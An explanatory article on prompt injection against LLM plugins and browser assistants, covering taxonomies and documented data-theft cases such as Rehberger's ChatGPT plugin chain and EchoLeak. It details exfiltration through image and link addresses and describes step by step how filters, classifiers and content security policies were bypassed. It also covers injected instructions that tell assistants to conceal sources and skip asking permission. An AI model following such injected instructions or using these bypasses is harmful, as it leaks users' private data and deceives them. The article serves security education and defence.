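# Prompt injection in LLM plugins and browser assistants: data theft and biased promotion

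## What are prompt injection, LLM plugins and browser assistants?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The model receives text to process, such as a web page to summarize, and follows an instruction in that text against the wishes of the user or developer. When models could only chat, this was mostly a source of jokes. Assistants now read their users' email, search the web and fill in forms, and a planted instruction can make them do these things for someone else. The possible results include data exfiltration, which is the unauthorized transfer of private data to an outsider, and biased promotion, in which planted instructions tilt a recommendation toward a product or source regardless of its merits for the user.

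Several people noticed the problem in 2022. Preamble, an AI security company, reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Ten days later, a Twitter user called @himbodhisattva asked whether a "prompt-injection attack" would work on services built on GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time. The problem drew wider attention in September, when Riley Goodside posted working examples and the software developer Simon Willison independently proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). Willison (2025) has since credited @himbodhisattva with coining it.

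### One stream of text

An assistant's model typically works from three kinds of text: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and whatever the software fetches for that request, such as a web page or an email. The software joins these into one long text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token, adds it to the text and repeats. It generates both its answers and its commands to other programs this way.

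In Goodside's example, the developer's part of the prompt told GPT-3 to translate the text that followed into French. That text told GPT-3 to ignore this instruction and print a taunt, and GPT-3 did. Goodside then added a warning to the developer's part that the text might contain tricks and that the model must not fall for them, but GPT-3 printed the taunt again.

Developers have since added role tags to the stream, so current models receive text labeled as system prompt, user message, the model's own reasoning, its answer, or output from a tool. The model should treat tool output as information and never as instructions. The company that runs the model controls the tags, but nothing outside the model enforces them. They are part of the model's input, and it has learned from training how much weight to give them and every other clue about who is speaking.

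Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured that weight in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of the five tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which tag surrounded a passage. Because the wording never varied, the classifier could learn only how the tags affected that activity. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a model whose internals OpenAI has made public. With the correct tags in place, the classifier gave the model's reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. With every tag removed, the figure was 83%. When the researchers labelled the entire conversation as user text, the figure was 85% again and the probability of "user" was 2%, which showed that the style of the passages had overridden their label.

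The same confusion shows in models' behavior. In another test, models had to summarize a web page while they had access to a file of secrets, and the page contained a hidden command to upload the file. With plain commands, the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reached the attacker's goal, was 0–2% for every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it was 26%. When the hidden text also imitated the model's own reasoning, the rate rose to between 56% and 70%. Rewording such imitations to keep the argument but remove the style cut their success rate from 61% to 10%. These models date from 2025, and outsiders can make the internal measurements only on open models. Still, the results explain why a model may ignore a crude attack but follow a version that imitates its own reasoning.

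### Direct, indirect and accidental injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction directly into the application. In September 2022, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer anyone who mentioned remote work. People soon used direct injection to make it threaten the president. This embarrassed the startup, but no bystander lost anything.

In indirect prompt injection, a third party places an instruction in content that the assistant will later read on someone else's behalf. Greshake, Abdelnabi, Mishra and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for*, along with a classification of the resulting threats. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), imagines recruitment software that asks a model to score CVs against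 a job description. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. He has no access to the recruiter's system, but the recruiter will feed it the CV. The victim is the user, in this case the recruiter, who may never see the hidden instruction.

Prompt injection can even happen without an attacker. Willison's *Accidental prompt injection against RAG applications* (2024) describes how someone built a demonstration chatbot on the documentation of one of Willison's programs and asked it for the meaning of life. The chatbot replied as a witty gerbil. Its search step had found nothing relevant in the documentation and returned the nearest match, release notes with a sample prompt that told a model to pretend to be a gerbil.

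Jailbreaking is different from prompt injection, although people often use the two terms interchangeably. A jailbreak is an attempt to get past the safety rules trained into a model, for example so that it will explain how to make napalm. In March 2024 Willison proposed that an attack counts as prompt injection only if an application joins trusted text with untrusted text. The distinction matters to anyone buying protection, because a filter trained to spot jailbreaks will probably let through an injected request to find the latest sales figures and forward them to a given address. Such a request breaks no safety rule. A good assistant should carry it out for its owner, but doing so for a stranger would be disastrous.

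Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap, since an attacker can use a jailbreaking technique to break a defence against injection, and some safety rules are in the system prompt, where an injection can override them. The security vendor Pillar Security notes in *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* that two standard catalogues, OWASP's top ten risks for LLM applications and MITRE ATLAS, file jailbreaking under prompt injection. This simplifies the catalogues but obscures whether the user is the attacker or the victim.

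### Why the SQL comparison misleads

The term "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, one of the best-known weaknesses of websites. SQL is the standard language for giving commands to databases. A carelessly written website may look up a visitor's account by pasting the name they typed directly into an SQL command. A malicious visitor can type punctuation that ends the name early, followed by a command of their own, such as one that deletes the whole table of users. The database then carries out both commands.

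Programmers prevent this with parameterized queries. The website sends the database a command with a gap in it and sends the name separately. The database treats whatever arrives for the gap as a value, so nothing the visitor types can become a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for the same arrangement in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out to him that a version of GPT-3 already had two such slots, but injection through the data slot worked on it anyway. By April 2023 he had concluded that a true equivalent was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current design of language models.

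The NCSC similarly changed its mind. It had once suggested that prompt injection might prove to be the "SQL injection of the future", according to *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), by the security vendor Malwarebytes. In December 2025 the NCSC's David C called the comparison dangerous. His main reason is that a database executes commands but only stores or uses data, so the known fixes for SQL injection enforce a distinction that already exists. Inside a language model there is no such distinction, "only ever 'next token'". Training a model to prefer the developer's instructions, or marking which part of the text is data, adds the distinction to a system that was not built on it.

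He also worries that engineers who have dealt with SQL injection tend to assume they understand prompt injection too, and so wait for a fix or buy a product that promises one. SQL injection is nearly 30 years old. It peaked around 2010, when websites everywhere depended on databases and few had protected them, and it took a decade of breaches to change habits. He fears that developers are now building language models into most applications in the same way, and there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a complete fix.

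Role tags provide some separation, and models may learn to follow them better. The low success of plain attacks in the tests by Ye and colleagues suggests that some of this has already happened. But a parameterized query works no matter what the attacker writes, whereas a model's learned habit of ignoring injected instructions depends on how they are worded.

### Plugins, connectors and browsers

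How much an injection can do depends on what the model can access. A model by itself only produces text, and another program has to turn that text into an action. Plugins, in the broad sense, are add-ons that let an assistant fetch data or act through another service. Vendors also call them tools, connectors, apps or skills.

OpenAI announced the first plugins for ChatGPT on 23 March 2023, with partners that included Expedia, Instacart, Slack and Zapier. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) explains how they work. The plugin's developer writes a description of what the service can do, including a version meant for the model. When a user switches the plugin on, ChatGPT adds the plugin's documentation to the conversation. The model can then write a request to the service, and the service's reply is added to the conversation as well. Text written by outsiders can therefore enter the conversation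 through both the plugin's description and its results. OpenAI's testers had found that plugins, if released without safeguards, could perform sophisticated prompt injection and send fraudulent emails.

Microsoft's Bing Chat brought the issue to the browser around the same time. It could run in a sidebar of the Edge browser and, if the user allowed it, read the open page. Greshake and colleagues found that it also acted on instructions in the page that were invisible to the user.

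OpenAI predicted in its plugin announcement that open standards would emerge for connecting applications to AI. The standard that caught on was the Model Context Protocol (MCP), published in November 2024 by a competitor, Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Under MCP, a program called an MCP server describes in words what a service offers and passes requests and results between the assistant and the service. Any assistant that supports the standard can use any MCP server, no matter who wrote it. "Connector" usually means a plugin with continuing access to one of the user's accounts, such as a mailbox or a file store. If a connector gives the assistant access to a mailbox, anyone who knows the user's email address can get text to the model by sending an email.

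A browser assistant is an AI assistant built into or added to a web browser. It can read pages, and some versions also click, type and navigate for the user. OpenAI launched a browser with a built-in assistant, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025. Its chat panel could read the page on display, and an experimental "agent mode", which Willison described at the launch, could operate the page. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, acknowledged that prompt injection was "a frontier, unsolved security problem". In a statement that Willison reproduced, Stuckey wrote that an attacker's goal could be as simple as biasing the agent's opinion while it shops or as consequential as leaking private data.

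*OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year* (Hale, 2026) reported the closure in July, and Atlas stopped working on 9 August 2026. Its abilities moved into a Chrome extension, which OpenAI upgraded on 15 October. In the extension's Chat mode, ChatGPT can read and compare the user's open tabs. In Work mode it can also send messages, fill in forms and download files, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ya puede leer y controlar las pestañas abiertas en Chrome* (2026). With permission, it does so on sites where the user is already signed in, such as Gmail or Salesforce. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* reports that the extension has about 7 million users and also runs in Edge, Brave and Opera. SMARTmania's *ChatGPT nyní umí nahlížet do záložek v prohlížeči* (2026) reports that ChatGPT asks by default before it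 works on each new site, and that OpenAI also offers a browser inside its desktop app and another on its own servers.

Google's counterpart is Gemini in Chrome. Its "auto browse" feature can compare prices across websites, put items in a shopping cart and apply discounts, according to Kumari (2026), *Google expands Gemini in Chrome with 'auto browse' in India*. When auto browse launched in early 2026, it was available only with Google's most expensive AI subscriptions. On 4 December, Google extended it to the cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India, according to McNeal (2026), *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*. Hindustan Times' *Google Chrome can turn your desktop or Android device into an agentic* quotes Google as saying that it trains its models "to detect known threats, such as prompt injection" and that auto browse asks for confirmation before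 "some sensitive tasks". This wording does not promise detection of new threats or confirmation before every sensitive task.

### The confused deputy

In computer security, a "confused deputy" is a program with legitimate authority that someone else tricks into using that authority on their behalf. These assistants are in the same position. An attacker who cannot open a victim's mailbox needs only to get a request to an assistant that the victim has given access. David C prefers this comparison to the one with SQL injection, but he adds that programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, while a language model is "inherently confusable". He advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool the model can call.

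Three weeks after OpenAI announced plugins, *Prompt injection: What's the worst that can happen?* (Willison, 2023) described the harm that prompt injection could do. It began with a prototype by another developer, Justin Alvey, that searched its owner's email and sent replies on spoken command. A stranger could email this assistant instructions to forward the owner's most interesting recent emails to the stranger, then delete them along with the message itself. Nothing in the basic design would prevent this. Willison did not attack Alvey's prototype, but he ran a related demonstration against his own plugin, which let ChatGPT query a database. An email that arrived through a second plugin could instruct the model to look up customer records and put them in a link for the user to click. Each plugin was reasonable by itself, and Willison worried most about the growing number of combinations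 of plugins.

The same post covers biased promotion, starting with a harmless example. Mark Riedl, an academic, had added white text on a white background to his profile page, asking Bing to mention that he was an expert on time travel, and Bing described him as one. Willison then imagined a shop hiding text on its website to ask any model comparing products to favor the shop's own. The shop example was hypothetical in April 2023, but he expected such "LLM-optimization" to follow very quickly, as a successor to search engine optimization.

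## How are injection attacks classified?

The terms "direct" and "indirect" indicate whether the user is the attacker or the victim, but they don't distinguish stealing a user's emails from biasing a shoe recommendation. Researchers, standards groups and security vendors have developed more detailed schemes for different purposes, and they disagree about which attacks are worst.

### Delivery routes and harms

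In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake and colleagues sort attacks into four groups, the first three defined by how the text reaches the model. In a passive injection, the attacker places text in a web page or document that the assistant later retrieves, while in an active one, the attacker sends it to the victim, for example by email. In a user-driven injection, the user copies text from the attacker's website and pastes it into a chatbot. The fourth group, hidden injections, covers encoded text, instructions inside images, and short instructions to fetch a longer injection. This group overlaps with the others, since an injection on a web page can be both passive and hidden.

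They also sorted attacks into six kinds of harm: information gathering, fraud, intrusion (gaining control of the assistant or the systems around it), malware, manipulated content and loss of availability. Data theft falls under information gathering, and biased promotion under manipulated content, where they listed undisclosed advertising, disinformation and the blocking of particular news sources.

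The researchers classified attacks mainly by harm rather than technique because they expected techniques to change. The six classes still fit attacks on products that did not exist in 2023. A single attack can fall into two classes, though, as in one test on Bing Chat that used fraud to gather information. A planted prompt told the model to get the user's real name without raising suspicion, and a researcher played the user, a journalist. The chatbot made small talk about his work, asked whether he wrote under his own name, and later offered him a link to an "exclusive" community, with his name scrambled in the link's address.

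### Codes for reports

Most security teams take the standard labels they need for audits and incident reports from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, or MITRE, an American research organization. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* defines the problem as prompts that alter a model's behavior or output in unintended ways, whether or not a person can see them. This definition doesn't require an attacker, so it also covers accidental cases such as Willison's gerbil.

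OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its top ten on 3 August. Prompt injection is still first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or freedom than its job requires. Stealing emails through an assistant could involve all three. Biased promotion has no entry of its own. The closest entry is misinformation, in seventh place, which covers misleading output credible enough to influence a decision.

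The codes need a year because their meanings can change between editions. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide by a vendor of AI testing tools, notes that LLM06 was excessive agency in the 2025 edition and is now "unbounded consumption", which includes running up someone's computing bill. OWASP also has a separate list for agents, meaning models that act through tools and carry memory between sessions. An attack on a browser assistant may belong on both lists.

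Prompt injection ranks high on OWASP's list despite few recorded incidents. According to Respan, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents across all risks and classified 6,639 of them, but based only a quarter of the ranking on this record and the rest on a vote among practitioners. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes the low count to teams fighting injection so hard that few clean exploits reach public databases. That may be true, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried injection, or if people classified incidents by what leaked rather than by how the attacker got in.

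MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, in which prompt injection has the code AML.T0051. The *Direct* and *Indirect* entries (AML.T0051.000 and AML.T0051.001) follow the usual distinction. A third entry, *Triggered* (AML.T0051.002), covers text that takes effect on a user action or an event in the victim's environment. An email whose instructions take effect only when the user types a certain word could therefore be classified as both *Indirect* and *Triggered*. All three entries describe how the attack gets in, so an analyst has to record the resulting theft or promotion separately.

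### Intent, delivery and wording

Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, based its 2026 scheme on injections that it had detected in web pages. The scheme separates what the attacker wants from how the attacker delivers and words the text. Only the first of these determines severity:

| Severity | What the attacker seeks | Unit 42's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Disruption without lasting harm | Nonsense output, blocking of scrapers |
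| Medium | A biased answer in a non-financial context | A favorable hiring decision, only positive reviews |
| High | Money, or a way past a security check | Unauthorized payments, approval of scam advertisements, recommendations for phishing sites |
| Critical | Damage to systems, or large leaks of data | Deleted databases, leaked contact lists, leaked system prompts |

Unit 42 uses the term "jailbreak methods" for the wording of an injection, even when the injected request breaks no safety rule. In 85% of its cases, the wording was social engineering, such as a false claim to speak for the developer. Other attackers tried to get past filters for suspicious phrases by encoding the text, replacing letters with look-alikes from another alphabet, inserting invisible characters, or splitting one command across several parts of the page.

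Attackers deliver injections largely by hiding the text from people. A browser draws the page for the user, but an assistant often receives text extracted from the page's code, so words the user can't see can still reach the model. An attacker can shrink the letters to zero size, make them transparent, match them to the background color, move them off the screen or tell the browser not to display them. Comments, metadata and the attributes of page elements also hold text that a browser does not normally draw. A script can add the instruction some time after the page loads, when a security scanner may already have finished. An attacker can also put the instruction after the # sign in a link to someone else's website, without changing the site. The creator of one scam advertisement combined many of these methods in 24 injection attempts on a single page, with labels in the code to keep track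 of them.

Many attackers do not hide their injections. Plain visible text was the largest delivery category in Unit 42's sample, at 38%, and some of it was in page footers, which few people read. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found about 70% of injections in parts of the page that browsers do not display. The two samples are hard to compare because Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, and the results of two internet-scanning services, for 3,963 typical phrases such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Their search would have missed injections that used none of these phrases, such as a shop's plain request that assistants recommend it.

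### The promptware kill chain

Security analysts use the term "kill chain" for the sequence of stages in an attack. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argued that injection is only the first of seven stages in what they call promptware, a kind of malware that consists of prompts:

1. Initial access: the attacker's text enters the model's input.
2. Privilege escalation: the text overcomes the model's safety training or its developer's rules, usually by jailbreaking.
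3. Reconnaissance: the hijacked model looks for files, tools and other things the attacker could use.
4. Persistence: the instructions survive for later use.
5. Command and control: the assistant keeps fetching new orders from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other applications, users or devices.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker gets the data, the payment or whatever else the attack was for.

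Attackers can skip or merge stages, and the researchers call the chain "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy". In one of their examples, a 2025 demonstration against Google Assistant, an invitation placed an instruction in the victim's calendar, and the assistant read it when the victim asked about upcoming events. The instruction gave the assistant a new role and told it to wait for the victim to say thanks. When the victim did, the assistant opened Zoom, which streamed video of the victim to the attacker. The attack used five stages, with no reconnaissance and no command and control.

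Brodt and colleagues analyzed 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026, but they give three different counts of attacks that passed through four or more stages. Their abstract gives "at least twenty-one" and their introduction gives "at least fifteen". Their breakdown by period adds up to 22, of which 13 reached four stages and nine reached five, the most any attack reached. Fifteen is the number for 2025–2026 alone, so the introduction probably leaves out the seven from 2024.

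They take the rise from none in 2023 as a sign that attacks are maturing. But most of the 36 cases are demonstrations, so the rise is better evidence about researchers than about criminals. The threshold is also lower than it sounds. An email that sits in a mailbox until the assistant retrieves it counts as persistent, so a fairly simple theft by email can reach four stages.

The chain is more useful for planning defences, since a defender who fails to stop the injection can still interrupt a later stage. Brodt and colleagues found plenty of work on the first two stages, three kinds of defence against lateral movement and none against reconnaissance. The chain is less useful for biased promotion. They classified a December 2024 test, in which hidden text on a web page changed ChatGPT's search answers, as having only two stages. A shop's attack doesn't need to spread or receive further instructions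 if the first answer already recommends the shop's product.

### Seven questions to ask about an attack

None of these schemes describes an attack completely, but together they suggest seven questions: who plants the text, where it enters, how it escapes notice, what triggers it, whether it persists, what the assistant is allowed to do, and what the attacker wants.

Who plants the text matters because a list of trusted websites does not protect against a stranger's comment on one of them. Khodayari and colleagues traced 81% of the injections in their main sample to website operators, 18% to contributors such as people who post job advertisements, and 2% to commenters and other users. But an operator can put the same text on thousands of pages. Counted by website, users were responsible for injections on 81 of 285 sites (28%).

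Attacks can be classified by how long they persist. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) criticizes earlier surveys for treating attacks as instantaneous. Chu separates attacks that act within a single call to the model from those that last for a session and those that carry over into later sessions, and found no benchmark that tested the last kind. Brodt and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of persistent attack. A poisoned document or email takes effect again only if the assistant retrieves it again, whereas memory poisoning, which plants the instruction in the assistant's saved memory, affects every later conversation.

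Two invented cases show how to apply the questions. In one, a stranger sends an office worker a calendar invitation containing instructions for her AI assistant to find passwords in her email and send them to him. In the other, a shop adds a line to its product page with instructions for AI assistants to recommend its headphones.

| Question | Calendar invitation | Shop page |
|---|---|---|
| Who plants the text? | A stranger who knows her email address | The shop's owner |
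| Where does it enter? | Through the calendar connector | Through a page the assistant reads to compare products |
| How does it escape notice? | It is at the end of a long event description | It is white text on a white background |
| What triggers it? | She asks what meetings she has this week | A shopper asks which headphones to buy |
| Does it persist? | Yes, while the event is in her calendar, but it acts only when the assistant retrieves it | Yes, while the page is online, but it acts only when the assistant retrieves it |
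| What authority does the assistant hold? | It can read her email and send messages | It can only give advice |
| What does the attacker want? | Passwords | A sale |

The invitation is easy to classify. Greshake and colleagues would call it active delivery and information gathering, it is indirect in ATLAS, and Unit 42 would rate it critical. The shop page is harder. Unit 42's medium level covers biased answers "in non-financial contexts", but the shop has a financial motive. Its high level covers recommendations for malicious websites, but the headphones may be perfectly good. Unit 42 gave a medium rating to a spa's page that demanded glowing reviews, even though the spa also had a financial motive.

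The harm depends most on what the assistant is allowed to do. The stranger would get no passwords from the office worker's assistant if it had no way to send data out. If the shopper's assistant could pay with a saved card, the same white text might lead to a purchase that nobody approved.

### Is a leaked system prompt worse than a fraudulent payment?

Unit 42 grades a leaked system prompt as critical and an unauthorized payment as only high. It grades by the attacker's intent because a scan finds the planted text but seldom shows whether the attack succeeded. Grading by intent is reasonable for deciding which pages to block first, but it is a poor measure of harm. A hidden line that tells any visiting AI to delete its database gets the top grade, even if the only AIs that read the page are summarizers without access to a database.

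The high grade can be defended because an attacker can study a leaked system prompt to write better jailbreaks, so one leak could help with attacks on everyone who uses the application. But that harm depends on a further attack, whereas a fraudulent $5,000 payment harms the victim immediately. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises that the system prompt "should not be considered a secret" or used as a security control. A developer who follows this advice loses little when the prompt leaks.

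OWASP has since widened the entry and renamed it "hidden context exposure". According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, it is eighth on the 2026 list. Excessive agency, the entry that best fits a payment an assistant should not have been able to make, is third. Because the list is based mostly on a vote, these rankings only weakly support reversing Unit 42's order.

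Leaking a system prompt that contains no secrets should rank as less severe than an unauthorized payment, because the damage from a leak depends on what the prompt contains. If a developer has put a password in the prompt, the leak may well be worse than a fraudulent payment, but the password is what makes it serious, and Unit 42 already has a critical category for leaks of sensitive information. It would also help to record separately the instructions in the injected text, what the assistant that read it could have done, and what the assistant did. For most injections found on public web pages, investigators could record only the instructions.

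## How does an injected instruction get private data out through a plugin or chat window?

An injected instruction can steal private data only if the assistant has three things: access to private data, exposure to text that an outsider can influence, and a way to send data out. Willison (2025) named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*.

Removing any one part stops the theft, even if the model would follow the injected instruction. In the example of the office worker, a calendar invitation contained an instruction for her assistant to send her passwords to a stranger. The assistant can't send them without an outgoing channel. If it can't read her email, it has no passwords to send, and if it never reads text from strangers, it never receives the instruction. Removing the outgoing channel doesn't prevent other harms, since an injection can still make the assistant delete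 files or give biased product recommendations.

The three parts are hard to keep separate in practice. A mailbox connector supplies both private data and text from strangers. Willison's example of a plugin with all three parts is the official MCP server of GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. It could read the user's private code and public problem reports, which anyone can file, and it could publish proposed changes that exposed the private code. When researchers report a leak in a finished product, the vendor usually closes the outgoing channel. But a user who combines plugins from different makers may create a channel that no vendor has checked.

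### Images, links, web requests and other plugins

The best-known way to get data out is through an image. Chat windows commonly convert Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, into headings, links and pictures. To show a picture, the model writes its web address, and the user's browser fetches the picture from there. A web address can carry extra text, which the server receiving the request can record. An injected instruction can therefore make the model find private data, add it to an address on the attacker's server, and write that address as an image. The browser sends the data when it tries to display the picture, even if no picture exists.

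*New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (Willison, 2023) reports that Roman Samoilenko demonstrated in April 2023 how a one-pixel image could carry private data out of ChatGPT. The same method still worked in new products almost three years later. Willison's running list of such leaks, *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, describes a January 2026 case involving the email program Superhuman. When a user asked its assistant to summarize recent mail, one malicious email made the assistant send out the contents of dozens of others through an image address.

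A link works the same way, but the user has to click it. The attacker can give it a harmless label, and the user may not be able to see the stolen data even by inspecting the address. *Microsoft Copilot*, from security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes how he had Copilot encode data in invisible characters and put them in a link. His demonstrations extracted sales figures and login codes.

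If the assistant has a browsing tool, the tool can open the attacker's address itself, so the chat doesn't have to display an image or a link. Anthropic tried to prevent this by letting Claude open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already opened. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul got around this rule. Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter and a pretext for Claude to spell out the user's name by following the links. The order of the page visits gave him the name, and he also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on pages it had fetched.

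Other plugins can leak much more, including entire messages if they can send email and documents if they can upload files. Restricting where the data can go does not always prevent this. In January 2026 the security company Prompt Armor got Claude Cowork, an assistant that works with a user's files, to upload them to Anthropic's storage service, which was on its list of approved destinations. The upload used the attacker's account key, so the attacker could collect the files. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork needed approval to send email anywhere except the user's own inbox. But emails to that inbox could contain images, and when the user opened such an email, the image addresses could leak download links for the user's files.

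### How much data fits in a web address?

Web addresses allow only certain characters, so an attacker will usually have the model encode the data first. A common method is Base64, which represents every six bits of data as one of 64 characters. Three bytes, or 24 bits, therefore become four characters.

An address with room for 2,000 characters of encoded data can carry 2,000 × 3/4 = 1,500 bytes. In plain English text a character is one byte, so this is about 250 words, enough for a short email or a password reset link. A six-digit login code needs eight encoded characters. The attacker can also ask for several images, or have the model pick out the most valuable details instead of copying everything.

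Microsoft (2025), in an account of its defences, describes "covert channels", in which the attacker learns something from whether the assistant uses a tool at all. Each observation reveals at most one bit, but 20 are enough to identify a six-digit code, since 2^20 (1,048,576) exceeds the million possible values. The attacker would still have to make all 20 before the code expired.

To steal larger amounts of data, an attacker can store it elsewhere and leak only its location. Embrace The Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT* describes how Rehberger demonstrated this in September 2023. A web page instructed ChatGPT to "document" the user's conversation with any available plugin. Depending on what the user had enabled, the plugin made a PDF, a diagram or a video with subtitles, and returned a link to it. ChatGPT then put that link in an image address, and Rehberger could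 open the file. His earlier instruction to make a "backup" of the conversation had triggered a request for further confirmation, but the word "document" did not.

### The 2023 ChatGPT plugin chain

Rehberger had already used two plugins together in May 2023, two months after OpenAI announced plugins. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* describes how he noticed that text on a website could make ChatGPT search for flights through the Expedia plugin without the user asking. The output of one plugin could therefore trigger another. He looked for a plugin with access to something more valuable and chose Zapier's, which could read the user's email with the user's permission.

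The attack took five steps:

1. The user asked ChatGPT to open a web page with WebPilot, a browsing plugin.
2. WebPilot returned the text of the page, including Rehberger's instructions.
3. ChatGPT followed them and fetched the user's latest email through the Zapier plugin.
4. ChatGPT summarized the email in 20 words, encoded the summary and added it to an address on Rehberger's server.
5. ChatGPT had WebPilot open that address, which delivered the summary to Rehberger.

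The injected instructions arrived through WebPilot, which also sent the data out. The user had approved each plugin separately but had never asked for an email to go to a stranger.

The theft was visible in this demonstration. Rehberger had asked for a notice, so ChatGPT printed one saying that the injection had succeeded and that it was reading the user's email. In the output Willison quotes in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, it also announced that it would find the latest email, summarize it and load an address. A user who was watching might have understood what was happening, but ChatGPT did not ask for permission because the instructions discouraged it from doing so.

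Zapier promptly added a confirmation step that required the user to authenticate. An ordinary confirmation link in the chat would not have been enough, because an injection could have told ChatGPT to open it. The fix protected only Zapier's plugin. OpenAI required plugins that take actions to ask for user confirmation before it would list them, but Rehberger found that it did not seem to enforce the rule. In Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, he counted 445 approved plugins, 51 of which used OAuth, a standard way for a user to grant a service access to an account. He tested a few and found more that were vulnerable.

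One of them, Chat with Code, let a malicious web page switch all of a user's private GitHub projects to public. Anyone could then read the code on GitHub, so the attack needed no image or web request to send it out. OpenAI later removed the plugin from its store. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, Rehberger warned that actions which only read data are also dangerous. Reading a mailbox puts its contents into the conversation, where an injection can send them out by another route. A rule that requires confirmation only for changes would not cover the reading step.

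### The Bing Chat image leak

Rehberger had reported a simpler leak to Microsoft on 8 April 2023. According to Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, a comment or advertisement on a web page could take over Bing Chat when a user discussed that page with it. In his test, the page contained both the planted instructions and a secret. The same combination could arise on any site that shows a signed-in user private information next to other people's comments.

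The instructions took effect immediately, but they had Bing Chat wait for two turns of conversation before producing the image. Rehberger included the delay to show how much control an attacker had. The delay would also make it harder for a user to connect the image with the page. The image address carried any passwords on the page and a summary of the page and conversation. The summary was about 200 characters long, which takes 268 characters in Base64.

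Microsoft told Rehberger on 15 June that it had fixed the problem. His tests no longer worked, at least partly because of a new content security policy, a website's rules for where the browser may load material from. The policy allowed images from only four Bing domains. An injection could still make the model write the attacker's address, but the browser would not contact it. Microsoft calls such a defence "deterministic" because it blocks a particular technique regardless of what the model does. It says it used this approach for an image leak that Rehberger reported.

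OpenAI was slower to act on the same weakness in ChatGPT. It received Rehberger's report on 9 April 2023 and classified it as "won't fix". In December it made ChatGPT's website check with an OpenAI server that an image address is safe before loading it. Rehberger tested this check on its first day and described the results in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. He set up 36 image addresses, one for each letter and digit, and nine of them passed. He sent the word "hi" as two separate images. The iPhone app did not yet have the check. In 2025 Tenable, a security vendor, reported that it had also bypassed the check.

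### EchoLeak

The Bing attack required the user to open a page containing the attacker's text and talk to Bing Chat. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, started with an email that the victim never had to open. Copilot answers employees' questions with material from their mailboxes, files, internal websites and Teams chats. Aim Labs, the research group of the security vendor Aim Security, developed the attack, and Aim Security's Itay Ravia described it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025).

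The email first had to get past a classifier that Microsoft had trained to detect injections. The researchers addressed the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI or Copilot, and the classifier let them through. Copilot then had to retrieve the email, and it retrieves only material that seems relevant to the user's question. So the researchers wrote a long email with sections presented as guides to onboarding, leave of absence and other workplace subjects, and repeated the instructions in each. In their tests, Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, though Ravia gives no success rate.

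Once Copilot had read the instructions, it was supposed to take the most sensitive information available to it and put it in a web address. Microsoft had several protections against this, and the researchers bypassed them one at a time:

- **The link filter.** Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers. But Markdown lets a writer put the address either next to the link text or further down, like a footnote, and the filter missed the footnote form. This was enough for an attack that needed one click.
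- **The need for a click.** The footnote form also worked for images, which the browser tries to load by itself.
- **The content security policy.** The browser would load images only from approved domains, and the attacker's was not among them. The researchers searched the approved domains for a service that would fetch another address on request. They found one in SharePoint, but the victim had to accept an invitation first. A service in Teams had no such requirement. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address.

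The email also included an instruction to its "recipient" never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot did not list it as a source. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the attack, reports that the victim would have seen what looked like a broken link or image.

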